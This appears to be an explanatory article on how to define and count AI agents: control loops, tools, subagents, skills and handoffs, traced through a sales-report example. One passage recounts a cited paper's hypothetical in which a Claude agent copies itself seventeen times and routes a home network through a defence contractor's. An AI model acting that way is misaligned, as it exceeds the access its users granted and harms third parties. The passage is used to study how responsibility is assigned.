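# How to tell one AI agent from several: prompts, tools, control loops and stop conditions

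## What are the parts of an AI agent, and what does it mean to count agents?

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works through a task by taking an action, seeing the result, and using it to choose the next action. Examples include coding assistants that edit files and run tests, and systems that search the web for an hour and then write a report. Many products combine several such systems, and the people who build, test and regulate them routinely describe them as "one agent", "three agents" or "a swarm". These people do not all count the same way, so two engineers can agree on every fact about how a program works and still disagree about how many agents it contains.

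### The parts

A language model is a trained network that takes in text and produces the text that comes next. To query a database or send an email, it can only write a request, which ordinary software called the harness reads and carries out. In *Components of A Coding Agent*, Raschka compares the model to an engine and describes the agent as a control loop around it.

A tool is a function that the harness offers to run. The model receives a description of each tool and a specification of its inputs. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the company's model, Claude, never receives the code behind a tool, only this description and, later, the result. That code could therefore be a one-line lookup or could run a whole second agent, and the model would get text back either way.

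The system prompt contains the standing instructions that a developer places before the task to set the model's role and rules. The context is all the input the model has when it produces its next output: the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the user's request and everything added since.

*A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) calls models stateless because they keep nothing between calls. The context therefore has to supply enough of the history each time for the model to carry on sensibly. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) shows how OpenAI's coding agent Codex does this. Each new prompt begins with the whole of the previous one, and the harness appends the latest tool request and its result. The harness's record thus links the calls in a piece of work. The same model may be answering calls based on thousands of unrelated records at the same moment.

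The control loop is the repeated cycle of model output, harness action and updated context, and the stop condition is the rule that ends it. According to Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop*, this loop is the whole difference between a chatbot and an agent, because a chatbot returns text while an agent gets its own output back as new input until a stop condition is met.

### One loop, turn by turn

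Suppose a company wants a system to query its sales database, draft a monthly sales report from the figures, and email the report to the regional managers. The simplest design is one control loop with three tools, one for each subtask.

Before the first turn, the harness assembles the context from a system prompt (prepare sales reports, take every figure from the database), descriptions of the three tools, and a manager's request for the March report. The model produces a call to the query tool, with a database query as its input. Nothing has happened in the database yet. The harness checks the call, logs in with credentials that never enter the context, runs the query, and adds both the call and the returned rows to the context.

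On the second turn, the model receives all the earlier text plus the rows. It calls the drafting tool with the text of the report as input. The harness saves the text as a file and appends the file's name. On the third turn, the model calls the email tool with the file name and four addresses. A cautious developer would have the harness hold this call until a person approves it. The harness then sends the email and appends a confirmation. On the fourth turn, the model writes a sentence telling the manager that the report has gone out, and calls no tool. The harness treats text without a tool call as a final answer, so the loop ends.

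Developers can set other stop conditions too, such as a cap on turns or spending. In the documentation for its agent toolkit, Anthropic counts the closing message as a separate turn. A cap of two turns would stop the loop here after the report was drafted but before it was sent. With a cap of three, the email would go out, but the run would still end in an error because no turn remained for the final answer. Strands Agents, another toolkit, also allows outside cancellation and limits on tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

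Some loops run where the developer cannot see them. When Claude uses Anthropic's web search, Anthropic's servers run a loop of searches with its own iteration limit, but the developer's code treats the whole loop as a single request. Anyone counting loops has to decide whether to include these hidden ones.

### Whether, and how many

Whether the sales system is an agent at all is a question of classification. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, gives one criterion, which is that an agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. How many agents the system contains is a question of individuation, which means deciding where one agent stops and the next begins.

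Philosophers separate the same two questions about people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* distinguishes what it takes to be a person from what determines how many persons there are at a given time. Some philosophers hold that when surgeons cut the main connections between the two halves of a brain, two people come to share one body. Others doubt it, but both sides agree that there is at least one person.

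Counting also requires specifying what kind of thing to count. In 1884 Gottlob Frege observed that the same object is one deck of cards or fifty-two cards, an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats. Both counts are correct, and inspecting the cards more closely will not show which to prefer. If people use "agent" for several kinds of thing, the question "how many agents?" may likewise have several correct answers.

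Two of those kinds, configurations and runs, cause much of the trouble. A configuration is an agent's fixed specification: its model, system prompt, tools and stop condition. A run is one execution of a control loop, with its own history from start to stop. One configuration can have many runs at the same time, and a failed run does not prove that the configuration is bad.

Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* uses "agent" to mean the combination of a model, system prompt, tools and some add-ons. A developer creates the agent once and then starts sessions from it, each a running instance. Forty reports in progress would be forty sessions of one agent. By contrast, *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) describes each agent as having its own loop and local runtime state, among other things. Separate runs have separate histories, so under that usage forty reports in progress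 look like forty agents.

We can ask how many agents are running at noon, or whether an agent running at noon is the same one that was running at nine. A complete answer to the first question would leave the second open. Philosophers sometimes call these questions of "synchronic" and "diachronic" identity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the labels describe two sorts of situation in which to count, one involving a single moment and the other a stretch of time, rather than two sorts of identity. The second sort comes up constantly with software. A developer using Anthropic's toolkit can resume an old session with its context restored, or fork it so that two sessions share a past. When a history grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter stand-in and continues, as Bolin describes.

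### Five ways to build the sales report system

Build A is the loop already described, with one prompt, one history and all three tools.

Build B keeps the single loop and the single history but changes the instructions. At first the context holds a prompt about databases and only the query tool. Once the query returns its rows, the harness replaces these with a prompt about writing reports and the drafting tool, and later with a prompt about email and the email tool. Developers call such a transfer of control a handoff. The whole history carries over, so the model can still read the original query while it drafts.

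In build C, a main loop delegates each subtask to a new loop with its own prompt and tools, and a context that contains only what the main loop passed along. Each such run is a subagent, and it returns only its result. If the querying subagent tries three faulty queries before it finds a good one, the failures stay in its own context. They are private state, which is information that one part of a system holds and the other parts cannot access. *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) formally defines this arrangement and contrasts it with a skill, a package of instructions that an agent loads into its own context and follows itself. Adding a report-writing skill to build A would leave it with one loop and one history.

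Build D divides the work among the company's three sales regions. A short script starts three loops at the same time with the same model, prompt and tools. Each loop queries the data, then drafts and emails its region's report, and none can see the others' contexts. The loops start out identical except for the region's name, and they diverge as soon as the first rows come back.

Build E uses models from three vendors: one queries the database, one drafts, and one sends the mail. Each model runs in its own loop and logs in under its own credentials, and a script passes each model's output to the next.

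The number of "agents" in a build can depend on what one counts:

| Build | Models | Prompt-and-tool sets | Runs | Sets of credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one loop, all tools | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: one loop, prompt and tools swapped | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| C: main loop with three subagents | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| D: three identical loops in parallel | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| E: three companies' models | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

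Builds A and E get the same count in every column, but the counts for B, C and D depend on the column, and published papers differ on which one to use. *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* (2026), a software engineering paper, defines a multi-agent system as two or more language models that work together on a task. Read literally, that definition makes build E the only multi-agent system of the five. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) defines an agent above all by its system prompt and treats the model behind it as interchangeable in principle. By that rule, build B has three agents, build D has one that the script uses three times, and build E would keep the same count if all of it moved to a single vendor's model. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* gives each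 agent its own loop and runtime state, so by its rule B has one agent and D has three.

Another way to count agents is by product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of agents on the market, combines a company's ready-made agents and its custom agent builder into one listing when both serve comparable uses. A firm that sold any of the five builds as a sales report assistant would presumably get one entry.

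Even the makers of agent toolkits differ on whether build B is one agent or several. LangChain lets developers implement a handoff either as distinct agents or as a single agent whose prompt and tools change, and recommends the single agent for most purposes. OpenAI's *Running agents* describes the corresponding step of the loop as "switch agents and continue". According to its Python edition, the default setting passes the raw transcript to the next agent, so the later stages still have the earlier work. A developer could therefore move build B from LangChain to OpenAI's toolkit and go from one agent to three while hardly changing the model's input.

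In build C the number also depends on when you count. The whole job involves four runs. But in the usual form of delegation, as Docker describes it for its own agent software, the parent waits until the child has finished, so at most two runs are open at any moment, and one of those is idle.

### What depends on the number

OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* advises developers to start with one agent wherever possible, because splitting too early creates more prompts, traces to read and approval points without necessarily improving the work. A developer with build B cannot tell from this advice whether they have already split their agent, so it is easier to apply it by counting the parts. Build B has three prompts to maintain but only one history to search when something goes wrong, while build C has four prompts and four histories.

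The choice also affects performance. Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested the same packages of instructions on 64 long tasks, either loading them into one agent's context or handing them to subagents. Human-written packages rarely specified inputs and outputs, and with these the single context did as well as the subagents or better. With packages that did specify them, the subagents did better but used substantially more tokens. These differences between using one context and several don't depend on what the parts are called.

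Miscounting agents can distort a test measurement. Suppose a tester wants to know whether build C costs more than build A. In Anthropic's toolkit, one usage figure covers only the main loop and another covers the whole tree of runs. A tester who takes the main loop to be "the agent" and uses the first figure will leave out the three runs that did the work. If the tester also reads only the main loop's history, they will miss the faulty queries.

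Counting agents matters more when someone has to assign blame for harm. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a household in 2030 that lets a Claude agent speed up its internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a service built on another company's model, and sends out a cluster of small open-source agents. Three months later the FBI comes to the house, because the home network has been running through a defence contractor's. Are the Claudes one agent or eighteen? Do the small agents count at all, or are they parts of something larger? The paper argues that the answers matter in practice, because a penalty that falls on the wrong AI will not deter the one that did the harm.

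The same difficulty arises in a smaller accident, such as customers' names ending up in the sales system's emailed report. In build A, a single history shows the query that fetched the names, the draft that included them and the message that sent them out. In build E, the first vendor's model returned the table it was told to return, the second wrote up the table it received, and the third emailed the file. An investigator who counts build E as one agent will conclude that the agent leaked the names. One who counts three agents has to find out which of them did, and may find that each carried out its subtask exactly as instructed.

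## How has "agent" been defined, and can any definition be used for counting?

"Agent" has too many definitions for a dictionary to settle such a dispute. Willison gathered 211 of them from Twitter users and had Gemini, Google's language model, sort them into 13 groups. The problem is older than language models. *Intelligent agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995) repeats computer scientist Carl Hewitt's remark that the question "what is an agent?" embarrasses people who work on agents just as "what is intelligence?" embarrasses the wider AI field.

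Most of these definitions were also meant to distinguish agents from other software, and they give no rule for telling one agent from another.

### Definitions that sort systems

The best-known textbook definition comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who in 1995 described an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors (a robot's arm, for example). Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, point out that this definition depends heavily on what "environment" means. If it means whatever supplies a program's input and takes its output, then every program is an agent.

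Under this definition, build C, the main loop with three subagents, contains at least one agent but no definite number. The querying subagent qualifies because it perceives database rows and acts by sending queries. The main loop perceives its subagents' results and acts by starting them. The system as a whole perceives a manager's request and acts by sending email. Even the harness qualifies, since it perceives tool requests and acts by running them. Build A has the same problem on a smaller scale, since both the loop and its harness qualify.

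The international standard *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC, 2022) defines an AI agent as an automated entity that can sense its surroundings, react to them and act in pursuit of its goals. "Automated" means only that the entity functions without human intervention under specified conditions. An agent need not be autonomous, which the standard defines as being able to change its own goal or intended use without outside control. All the sales report systems could meet the definition of an agent, and so could many of their parts. Counting agents would therefore mean counting entities, and an "entity" could be a subagent or the whole system.

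A draft amendment that ISO/IEC (2025) put to a vote adds definitions of "prompt" and "large language model" but no new definition of "agent". *Agentic AI*, from oneM2M, a partnership of telecommunications standards bodies, applies the 2022 definition to agents built on language models.

In press material from October 2025, quoted by Willison, OpenAI defines an agent as a system that can do work independently on behalf of the user. From the user's side, builds A to D each contain one agent, because a manager who asks for a report and later finds it in the regional managers' inboxes has dealt with one such system, whichever build produced it. But the subagents in build C also work on the manager's behalf, through the main loop. If that indirect work counts, build C contains at least four agents.

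OpenAI uses the word differently. The description of its JavaScript toolkit defines agents as language models "configured with instructions, tools, guardrails, and handoffs", where a guardrail is a safety check. In the *Quickstart* sample code, the developer creates an agent with a name, instructions and tools, then passes it to a separate "runner" that executes it. A developer who passes the same agent to the runner three times has built something like build D with one agent in this sense. OpenAI also calls a product feature that operates a web browser "ChatGPT agent". Willison calls the company the biggest single source of confusion about the word that he knows of.

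Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which code written in advance determines the path through the model calls and tools, from agents, in which the model directs its own process and chooses its tools as it goes. Build A is an agent by this test. Build B is a mixture, because the model works freely within each stage but the harness decides when to swap the prompt and tools. Build D as a whole is a workflow, because it follows a fixed script, but each of the three self-directing loops inside it is an agent.

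Build C is harder to classify. It resembles a pattern in which a central model splits a task among worker models and combines their results. Anthropic lists this pattern as a workflow, even though the central model, not the code, chooses the subtasks. The distinction between workflows and agents is useful for deciding how much freedom to give a model. But it applies to both whole systems and parts of them, so it cannot determine how many agents there are.

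### Agents inside agents

Franklin and Graesser wanted a stricter definition than Russell and Norvig's. They define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and by acting affects what it will sense later. They admit that this definition includes thermostats, but it excludes a payroll program, because the program's output does not normally affect its later input and because it "runs once and then goes into a coma" until someone calls it again.

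Build A easily meets the first of these requirements, since every query changes what enters its context next. The second is debatable. Build A stops after four turns, much like the payroll program, but Franklin and Graesser also accept that a software agent typically runs until it decides not to. The model in build A decides when to write its final answer, so it seems fair to say that build A meets the second requirement too.

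Franklin and Graesser's definition can also leave it unclear how many agents a program contains. Sumpy was a program that looked after the files on a Unix computer. It had four parts: one wandered through the file system, one compressed files, one backed them up, and one put Sumpy to sleep when the machine was busy. Each part ran continuously, with its own way of sensing and acting and its own simple agenda. Franklin and Graesser conclude that Sumpy is "both an agent and a multiagent system", so the count could be one (the whole program), four (its parts) or five (the program and its parts).

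Any of these can be right, because their definition allows agents to contain agents. Another textbook definition, by David Poole and Alan Mackworth, also allows this. Willison quotes it, and its examples include humans, companies and countries. A firm with fifty employees would count as fifty-one agents, because the firm is also an agent. Anyone who asks how many agents there are therefore has to specify which level to count.

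Franklin and Graesser suggest that dividing a layered system into subagents is likely to work if every layer can sense and act, but unlikely to work if only the lowest layer senses and only the highest acts. Build C resembles the first kind of system, at least where a subagent can query the database, read the result and query again. Build E, the chain of three vendors' models, is closer to the second, because the first model reads the database, the second turns figures into prose and the third sends the email. Applied literally, the guidance favours treating build E as one agent, even though it has three models, three prompts, three runs and three sets of credentials. However, Franklin and Graesser were discussing layers within a single design, and few engineers would count build E as one agent.

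They also consider groups that should not count as a further agent. When several scheduling programs connect to arrange an appointment for their users and then disconnect, the group does not last long enough to qualify. Build D's three loops also end once their reports have gone out, so on this view they do not together form a fourth agent, and build D has at most three.

### Definitions with something to count

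A definition can be used for counting when it mentions something that comes in separate units. Wooldridge and Jennings list four properties of an agent in their "weak" sense: it works without direct intervention and has some control over its actions and internal state; interacts with other agents and possibly humans; responds in good time to changes around it; and takes the initiative in pursuing goals. They suggest picturing an agent as something like a Unix process, which is a running program with its own state.

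An operating system can list its processes, and one program can run as many processes, just as one configuration can have many runs. If we treat each loop with its own history as a process, builds A and B have one agent each, build C has four and build D has three. The comparison isn't literal, though, because a harness can run all three of build D's loops inside a single operating-system process. The requirement to interact with other agents is also a problem, because build A deals only with a manager and some tools, so a strict reader could refuse to call it an agent.

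Willison's definition, "tools in a loop to achieve a goal", also provides a unit to count. Willison uses "to achieve a goal" to mean that the loop has a stopping condition. He decided against requiring a user to set the goal, because in some systems another language model sets it for a subagent. Build C's subagents can therefore count as separate agents under this definition.

Counting loops gives the same numbers as counting processes only if we assume that each loop has a separate agent. A developer who thinks of the agent as the prompt and tools can hold that build D has one agent running three loops, and Willison's wording doesn't rule this out.

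Anthropic has used "agent" to count both runs and configurations. In an account of its research system, which Willison quotes in *19 posts tagged "agent-definitions"*, the company describes a multi-agent system as several language models that each use tools in a loop and work together. It reports that early versions mistakenly started 50 subagents for simple queries, where 50 is the number of runs. In the documentation for Claude Managed Agents, the company counts configurations.

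### Three formal definitions

Researchers who compare one agent with several have to specify what counts as one agent, and some have written formal definitions. Three recent papers describe an agent as a tuple, an ordered list of components. If an agent is nothing more than its tuple, two agents whose components all match are the same agent.

Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, defines an agent as a pair (ρ, φ), where ρ is a role description covering the agent's identity and expertise, and φ is a behavioural policy, by which Li means instructions for how the agent reasons and responds. Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, define an agent as a triple (b, p, τ) of a base language model, a system prompt and a set of tools. Both papers are about when a single agent can do the work of several. Kim,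 Gu and colleagues (2025) ran experiments on teams of agents, and in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* they define an agent by four components, (Φ, 𝒜, M, π): a reasoning policy, typically a language model; an action space, which is the set of available tool calls; an internal memory; and a decision function that takes the history so far and returns the next action.

| Part | Li | Xu and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
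|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Not in the tuple | Base model | Reasoning policy |
| Prompt | Role description and behavioural policy | System prompt | No separate component |
| Tools | Not in the tuple | Tool set | Action space |
| Memory | History belongs to the system | History belongs to the workflow | Internal memory |
| Stop condition | In the coordination protocol | Not in the tuple | With the orchestrator, where there is one |

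In Li's multi-agent system, a coordination protocol picks the first agent, passes it the history, appends its response, picks the next agent, and checks after each response whether to stop. The loop and its stop condition are part of this protocol, so an agent in Li's sense responds when called but has no loop of its own.

Kim and colleagues include the loop in their definition of each agent. At step t, the agent uses its history hₜ to choose an action αₜ = π(hₜ). The environment returns an observation oₜ, and the agent's history becomes hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ⊕ (αₜ, oₜ), where ⊕ means "with this appended". If the history exceeds the model's context limit, the system truncates it. Each agent has its own history, so two agents with the same model and tools can differ.

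Li also uses "agent" in a second sense. The symbol that first stood for a role and a policy stands for a base language model a few paragraphs later, in the definition of a single agent with skills. An agent is roughly a prompt in the first definition and a model in the second. A reader who applied the second sense to the first definition would count builds A to D as one agent each, because each uses one model.

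None of the three tuples includes a stop condition. Kim and colleagues let an orchestrator, the part that directs the other agents, end the work based on consensus or quality. Their experiments also cap the number of iterations, but the cap is not part of the agent. A two-turn cap that keeps build A from sending its email would therefore change the configuration but leave build A's tuple the same under all three definitions.

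### What the formal definitions count

These definitions give different counts only for Builds B and D. Build B has one loop and one history but three successive sets of instructions and tools. It fits Li's protocol almost exactly, because a shared history passes from one role to the next, so it counts as three agents. Xu and colleagues' definition also gives three, because the system prompt and tools change at each stage.

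Build D has one agent under both definitions. Its three loops share a model, a prompt and a set of tools, and each receives its region's name as part of the task. Li and Xu and colleagues each refer to a set of agents, and a mathematical set cannot contain the same member twice. The three identical tuples therefore count as one configuration, even though there are three runs.

The papers do not always keep to this. In a list of common architectures, Li includes "independent agents" that work on the same problem in parallel so that the system can keep the best answer. If their instructions are identical, they are a single agent by Li's own definition. Xu and colleagues can count them separately, because they draw a workflow as a graph in which each agent is a node and allow agents to differ by their position in it. Build D would then have three agents if a developer drew a box for each region,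 but only one if the developer drew a single box with an instruction to repeat it for each region.

Under Kim and colleagues' definition, build D has three agents because its loops have different memories. The loops begin with different region names and soon hold different database rows. In the paper's experimental designs, n workers that never communicate with one another likewise count as n agents, and the step that joins their outputs does not count as another. The count of three depends on taking "memory" to mean the contents of a particular run's history. If it meant only the type of memory a developer had specified, build D would have one agent again.

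Kim and colleagues also give a criterion in words, which follows earlier surveys. A single-agent system has "a solitary reasoning locus", meaning that one instance of a language model controls all perception, planning and action in one sequential loop. Using tools does not add an agent. Neither does self-reflection, in which a model criticises and revises its own work, because the criticism stays inside the same loop.

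By this criterion, build B is one agent. But its action space changes twice, from querying to drafting to emailing, so applying the same paper's tuple strictly could give three. One can reconcile the two counts by defining a single action space that contains every tool and treating the swaps as temporary restrictions on it. The paper does not discuss such a case, and the verbal criterion seems the better guide to the intended meaning.

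The phrase "one instance" also needs interpretation. Models are stateless, so a provider may answer successive calls in one conversation from different machines. If an instance were a copy of the model on a particular machine, build A could change from one agent to several for reasons neither the developer nor the user could observe. The criterion works better if an instance is a series of calls connected by a single history, which is very nearly what a run is.

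The results below are for the definitions that can produce a number, if we read OpenAI's definition from the user's side and assume that Willison's gives one agent per loop.

| Definition | Build A | Build B | Build C | Build D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's press definition: a system working for the user | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wooldridge and Jennings: a process with its own state | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
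| Willison: tools in a loop | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Li: role and policy | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Xu and colleagues: model, prompt and tools | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Kim and colleagues: one reasoning locus | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

Build C has four agents under every definition except OpenAI's, because each of its loops has its own instructions and its own history. A developer who has built only systems like A and C could use any of those definitions for years without noticing that they can give different counts.

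### Should the meaning be fixed?

There is a reasonable case for leaving "agent" loosely defined. Wooldridge and Jennings observe that disagreement about terminology hardly matters if many people are building useful applications. Russell and Norvig offered their notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and everything else. Franklin and Graesser quote them with approval and add that only mathematical concepts have sharp boundaries. In Franklin and Graesser's view, whether to call a group of programs one agent depends on what helps people communicate. An engineer who maintains prompts and an engineer who pays for computing time have good reason to want different counts of build D, so a single official number would be of little use to one of them.

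Wooldridge and Jennings nevertheless thought the question worth discussing, because otherwise "agent" might become a "noise" term that people misuse and that confuses researchers. Willison argues more practically that people who don't share a definition can spend a long time debating different things. For example, in October 2025, a day after Willison had accepted 2025 as the year of agents, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said in an interview that agents were about a decade away. As Willison noticed, Karpathy meant something like an employee or intern that one could hire, while Willison meant a model running tools in a loop, so both forecasts could have been correct.

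This kind of misunderstanding is harder to notice in a count than in a forecast, because a count looks exact. In May 2026 Willison added to his collection a remark by Boris Mann, who called the phrase "11 AI agents" meaningless and compared it to having 11 spreadsheets or 11 browser tabs open. Mann is right that such a figure reveals little about the work being done. But two people looking at the same browser will agree on the number of tabs, whereas they could disagree on the number of agents, because "11 agents" could mean 11 configurations or one configuration run 11 times.

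Agreeing on a general definition would not remove that ambiguity. Two developers who both accept "tools in a loop to achieve a goal" can still count either one agent or three in build D, depending on whether they think an agent can run more than one loop. They can avoid the question by reporting that build D has one configuration and three runs.

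## Does giving a subtask its own tools give it a separate control loop?

Giving a subtask its own tools does not give it a separate control loop. A tool set is a list that the harness shows the model, and the harness can change that list between turns while the same loop keeps running. A second loop exists only if the harness starts one, with its own context and its own ending. Developers often restrict the tools and start a new loop at the same time, which makes it look as though the tools produced the loop. For example, they write a prompt for emailing, allow it only the email tool, and run it as a subagent.

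### The difference in symbols

Piriyakulkij and colleagues set out the mechanics in a few equations. Let cₜ be the context at turn t, and let π be the language model. On each turn the model produces some text rₜ, picks a tool kₜ and supplies an input xₜ for it:

(rₜ, kₜ, xₜ) = π(cₜ)

The harness, written as a function E, runs the tool and obtains an output:

oₜ = E(kₜ, xₜ)

It then appends all four items to the context:

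cₜ₊₁ = cₜ ⊕ (rₜ, kₜ, xₜ, oₜ)

In the first turn of build A, k₁ is the query tool, x₁ is the database query and o₁ is the table of sales figures.

Suppose the company has a package of instructions for writing sales reports. The paper describes such a package as s = (d, m, R), where d is a short description that is always in the model's context, m is the instruction file, and R is supporting material such as scripts and examples. A developer can offer the package to the model as a skill or as a subagent, and either option adds one tool to the model's list.

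If the package is a skill, the call needs no input and returns the instructions:

E(AgentSkill(s), ∅) = m

The harness appends m to the context like any other tool output. The same loop then runs its next turn as usual, and the model can now read the instructions.

If the package is a subagent, the model has to supply an input xₜ, and the call starts a new context containing that input:

c′₀ = xₜ, with π′(·) = π(m ⊕ ·)

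The primes mark what belongs to the subagent. Its policy π′ is the same model with the instructions m placed ahead of whatever is in the new context. The subagent goes through turns of its own, following the same three equations as the main loop. If its last turn is turn n, the main loop receives only the text of that turn:

E(Subagent(s), xₜ) = r′ₙ

These equations don't include a tool set. The skill and the subagent can have exactly the same tools, and they differ in which context the work goes into. The choice of model doesn't matter either. Piriyakulkij and colleagues allow the subagent to run on a different model, but in their account its policy is separate because the harness sets it up separately and it communicates with the main agent only through xₜ and r′ₙ.

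That last condition is a little stricter than practice, including the paper's own. The prompt for each subagent in the experiments includes an instruction to give the exact path of any file it has created or edited. The main agent can then open the file and read far more than the subagent's last message contained. According to Anthropic, subagents in its coding agent, Claude Code, also start in the main conversation's working directory and get their own copy of the code only if a developer requests it. Two loops can therefore share a disk while keeping separate the text that the model reads on each turn.

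### The sales report, four ways

We can trace this turn by turn in the sales report job, assuming that every tool call works the first time and that a reply without a tool call ends the loop it occurs in.

The smallest change to build A is to hide the tools that the model doesn't need yet. On turn 1 the model has only the query tool. Once the rows are in the context, a line of code in the harness replaces that tool with the drafting tool. The other three turns go as they did in build A, except that the harness swaps tools once more before the email, and all four turns share one history. The querying stage has no ending of its own, so if the model had used turn 1 to ask which year's March figures the manager wanted, the harness would have treated the question as a final answer and ended the loop with nothing drafted or sent.

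Calling a skill adds a turn to the existing control loop but doesn't start a new loop. The model queries the database on turn 1, then calls the report-writing skill on turn 2 and receives its instructions. It drafts the report on turn 3 with both the instructions and the rows in its context, sends the email on turn 4 and finishes on turn 5. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* explains that the instructions enter the conversation as a single message and stay there for the rest of the session. The report-writing instructions are therefore still in context when the model sends the email, and no turn marks the end of the skill.

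Claude Code also lets a skill remove tools or switch to another model, but these changes last until the user's next message, even if the subtask finishes sooner. Suppose the report-writing skill removes the email tool so that the model cannot send a half-finished draft. The model then couldn't send the finished report either until the manager wrote again. The restriction applies to the conversation rather than the subtask because the subtask has no control loop of its own.

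In a handoff, the prompt changes along with the tools. Build B's harness makes the swap automatically once the rows arrive. In OpenAI's toolkit, the model triggers the swap by calling a tool, as OpenAI's *Handoffs* explains. For example, an agent that can hand work to a "Refund Agent" has a tool named `transfer_to_refund_agent`. In the sales system, the querying agent would fetch the rows on turn 1 and call a transfer tool on turn 2. The harness would then load the report writer's prompt and tools. The report writer would produce the draft on turn 3 and transfer control to the emailing agent on turn 4. The emailing agent would send the message on turn 5 and close the job on turn 6.

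The history carries over by default, as in build B. The querying agent never reaches a stop condition; the harness stops using its prompt, and no loop is waiting for the report writer to send something back. Docker's *Handoff Tool* makes the same distinction for Docker's own agent software. A handoff changes the session so that the receiving agent deals directly with the user, while a different tool, `transfer_task`, delegates a subtask and collects the result.

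A handoff is harder to classify when developers filter what the next agent sees. In the JavaScript edition of OpenAI's toolkit, the filter receives the history from before the run, the items generated before the handoff turn, and the items from that turn. One ready-made filter in the Python edition removes all tool calls. If that removed the sales figures, the report writer would have nothing to write about unless the querying agent had also put them in a message. A filter that left only a short summary would give the report writer a context almost as fresh as a subagent's. It still seems right to count one loop, because the turns continue towards a single ending and nothing returns to the querying agent. But the filtered history is incomplete, so anyone investigating a leak would also need the unfiltered record.

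With subagents, the job runs in four loops, each of which ends separately. On turn 1, the main loop calls the querying subagent with a request for March sales by region, then waits. The subagent starts with a new context, runs the query on its own turn 1 and writes out the figures on its turn 2. That second reply contains no tool call, so the subagent's loop ends, and the harness returns the text to the main loop as a tool result. The main loop then calls the drafting subagent and has to copy the figures into the request, because the drafting subagent cannot see them otherwise. It calls the emailing subagent in the same way, and the job ends only with the main loop's fourth reply.

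| Arrangement | Model calls | Contexts | Replies that end a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools switched on and off | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| One skill for report writing | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Two handoffs | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Three subagents | 10 | 4 | 4 |

Runkle, writing for LangChain, finds the same pattern in a smaller task, buying a coffee with a single purchasing tool. A skill or a handoff takes three model calls, and a subagent takes four because it runs its own loop and the result has to go back through the main agent.

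### Different tools are neither enough nor necessary

Giving a subtask its own tools is not enough to create a separate loop, since Build B has three sets of tools and only one loop. Separate loops don't need different tools either, because all three loops in Build D use the same set.

Loops can be separate even when they start with the same context. In build D, the loops work on different regions, so their contexts differ from the start. In Claude Code, however, a fork is a subagent that starts with the same system prompt, tools, model and message history as the conversation it comes from. Its first request can reuse the stored processing of the parent's prompt, which makes it cheaper than a fresh subagent. The fork is still a separate loop because the harness records its later turns, including its tool calls, outside the parent's conversation and returns only the final result.

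One agent definition can produce different tool sets. In Claude Code, a subagent can run in the foreground, where the main conversation waits for it, or in the background, where the conversation continues. Background subagents get fewer built-in tools. If the tools determined which agent was running, a code reviewer run in the background could be a different agent from the same reviewer run in the foreground.

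If a developer adds the line `context: fork` to a skill's file, Claude Code runs the skill as a subagent instead of loading its instructions into the conversation. The same instructions then start a second control loop. Despite the setting's name, the subagent does not inherit the conversation's history. Anthropic warns that this only makes sense if the file contains a task. If a skill only lists coding conventions, the subagent has guidelines but nothing to do, and it returns without useful output. Reference material like this can stay in an existing loop's context instead.

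Separate tools and separate loops often appear together, partly because developers are advised to combine them. Anthropic lists enforcing particular tool restrictions among the reasons to use a subagent. OpenAI recommends splitting off a specialist only when the next branch of the work needs different instructions, tools or policy. This is sensible advice about when to create another agent, but giving a subtask its own tools does not in itself create a separate loop.

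Another reason is technical, since removing a tool from a loop takes away an action but leaves the information. In build B, the model can no longer query the database when it writes the email, but all the rows are still in its context, including any customers' names that the query fetched by mistake. Build C's emailing subagent might receive only a file name and four addresses, in which case it could not copy a customer's name into the body of the message unless it opened the file or the main loop had passed the name along. A developer may therefore need only a shorter tool list to limit what a stage can do, but needs a separate context or a filtered history to limit the information it receives. The developer also chooses which login the harness uses to run the tool, and can do this the same way in either design.

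### Options: a policy and a stopping rule inside one agent

Even a subtask with its own way of working and its own ending need not be another agent. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards, has a standard example. In 1999 Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh described "options", which let an agent choose a whole course of action rather than one small step at a time. An option has three parts:

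ω = (I, π, β)

The initiation set I contains the situations in which the agent may start the option. The policy π determines what the agent does while the option runs. The termination condition β determines when the option stops.

A cleaning robot might have an option for returning to its charger. The robot can start the option whenever it is on the same floor as the charger, the option's policy steers it around the furniture, and the option terminates when the robot has docked. Most researchers would describe this as one robot with a docking option, not as a robot handing control to a docking agent, even though docking has its own policy and stopping rule and may use only the wheels.

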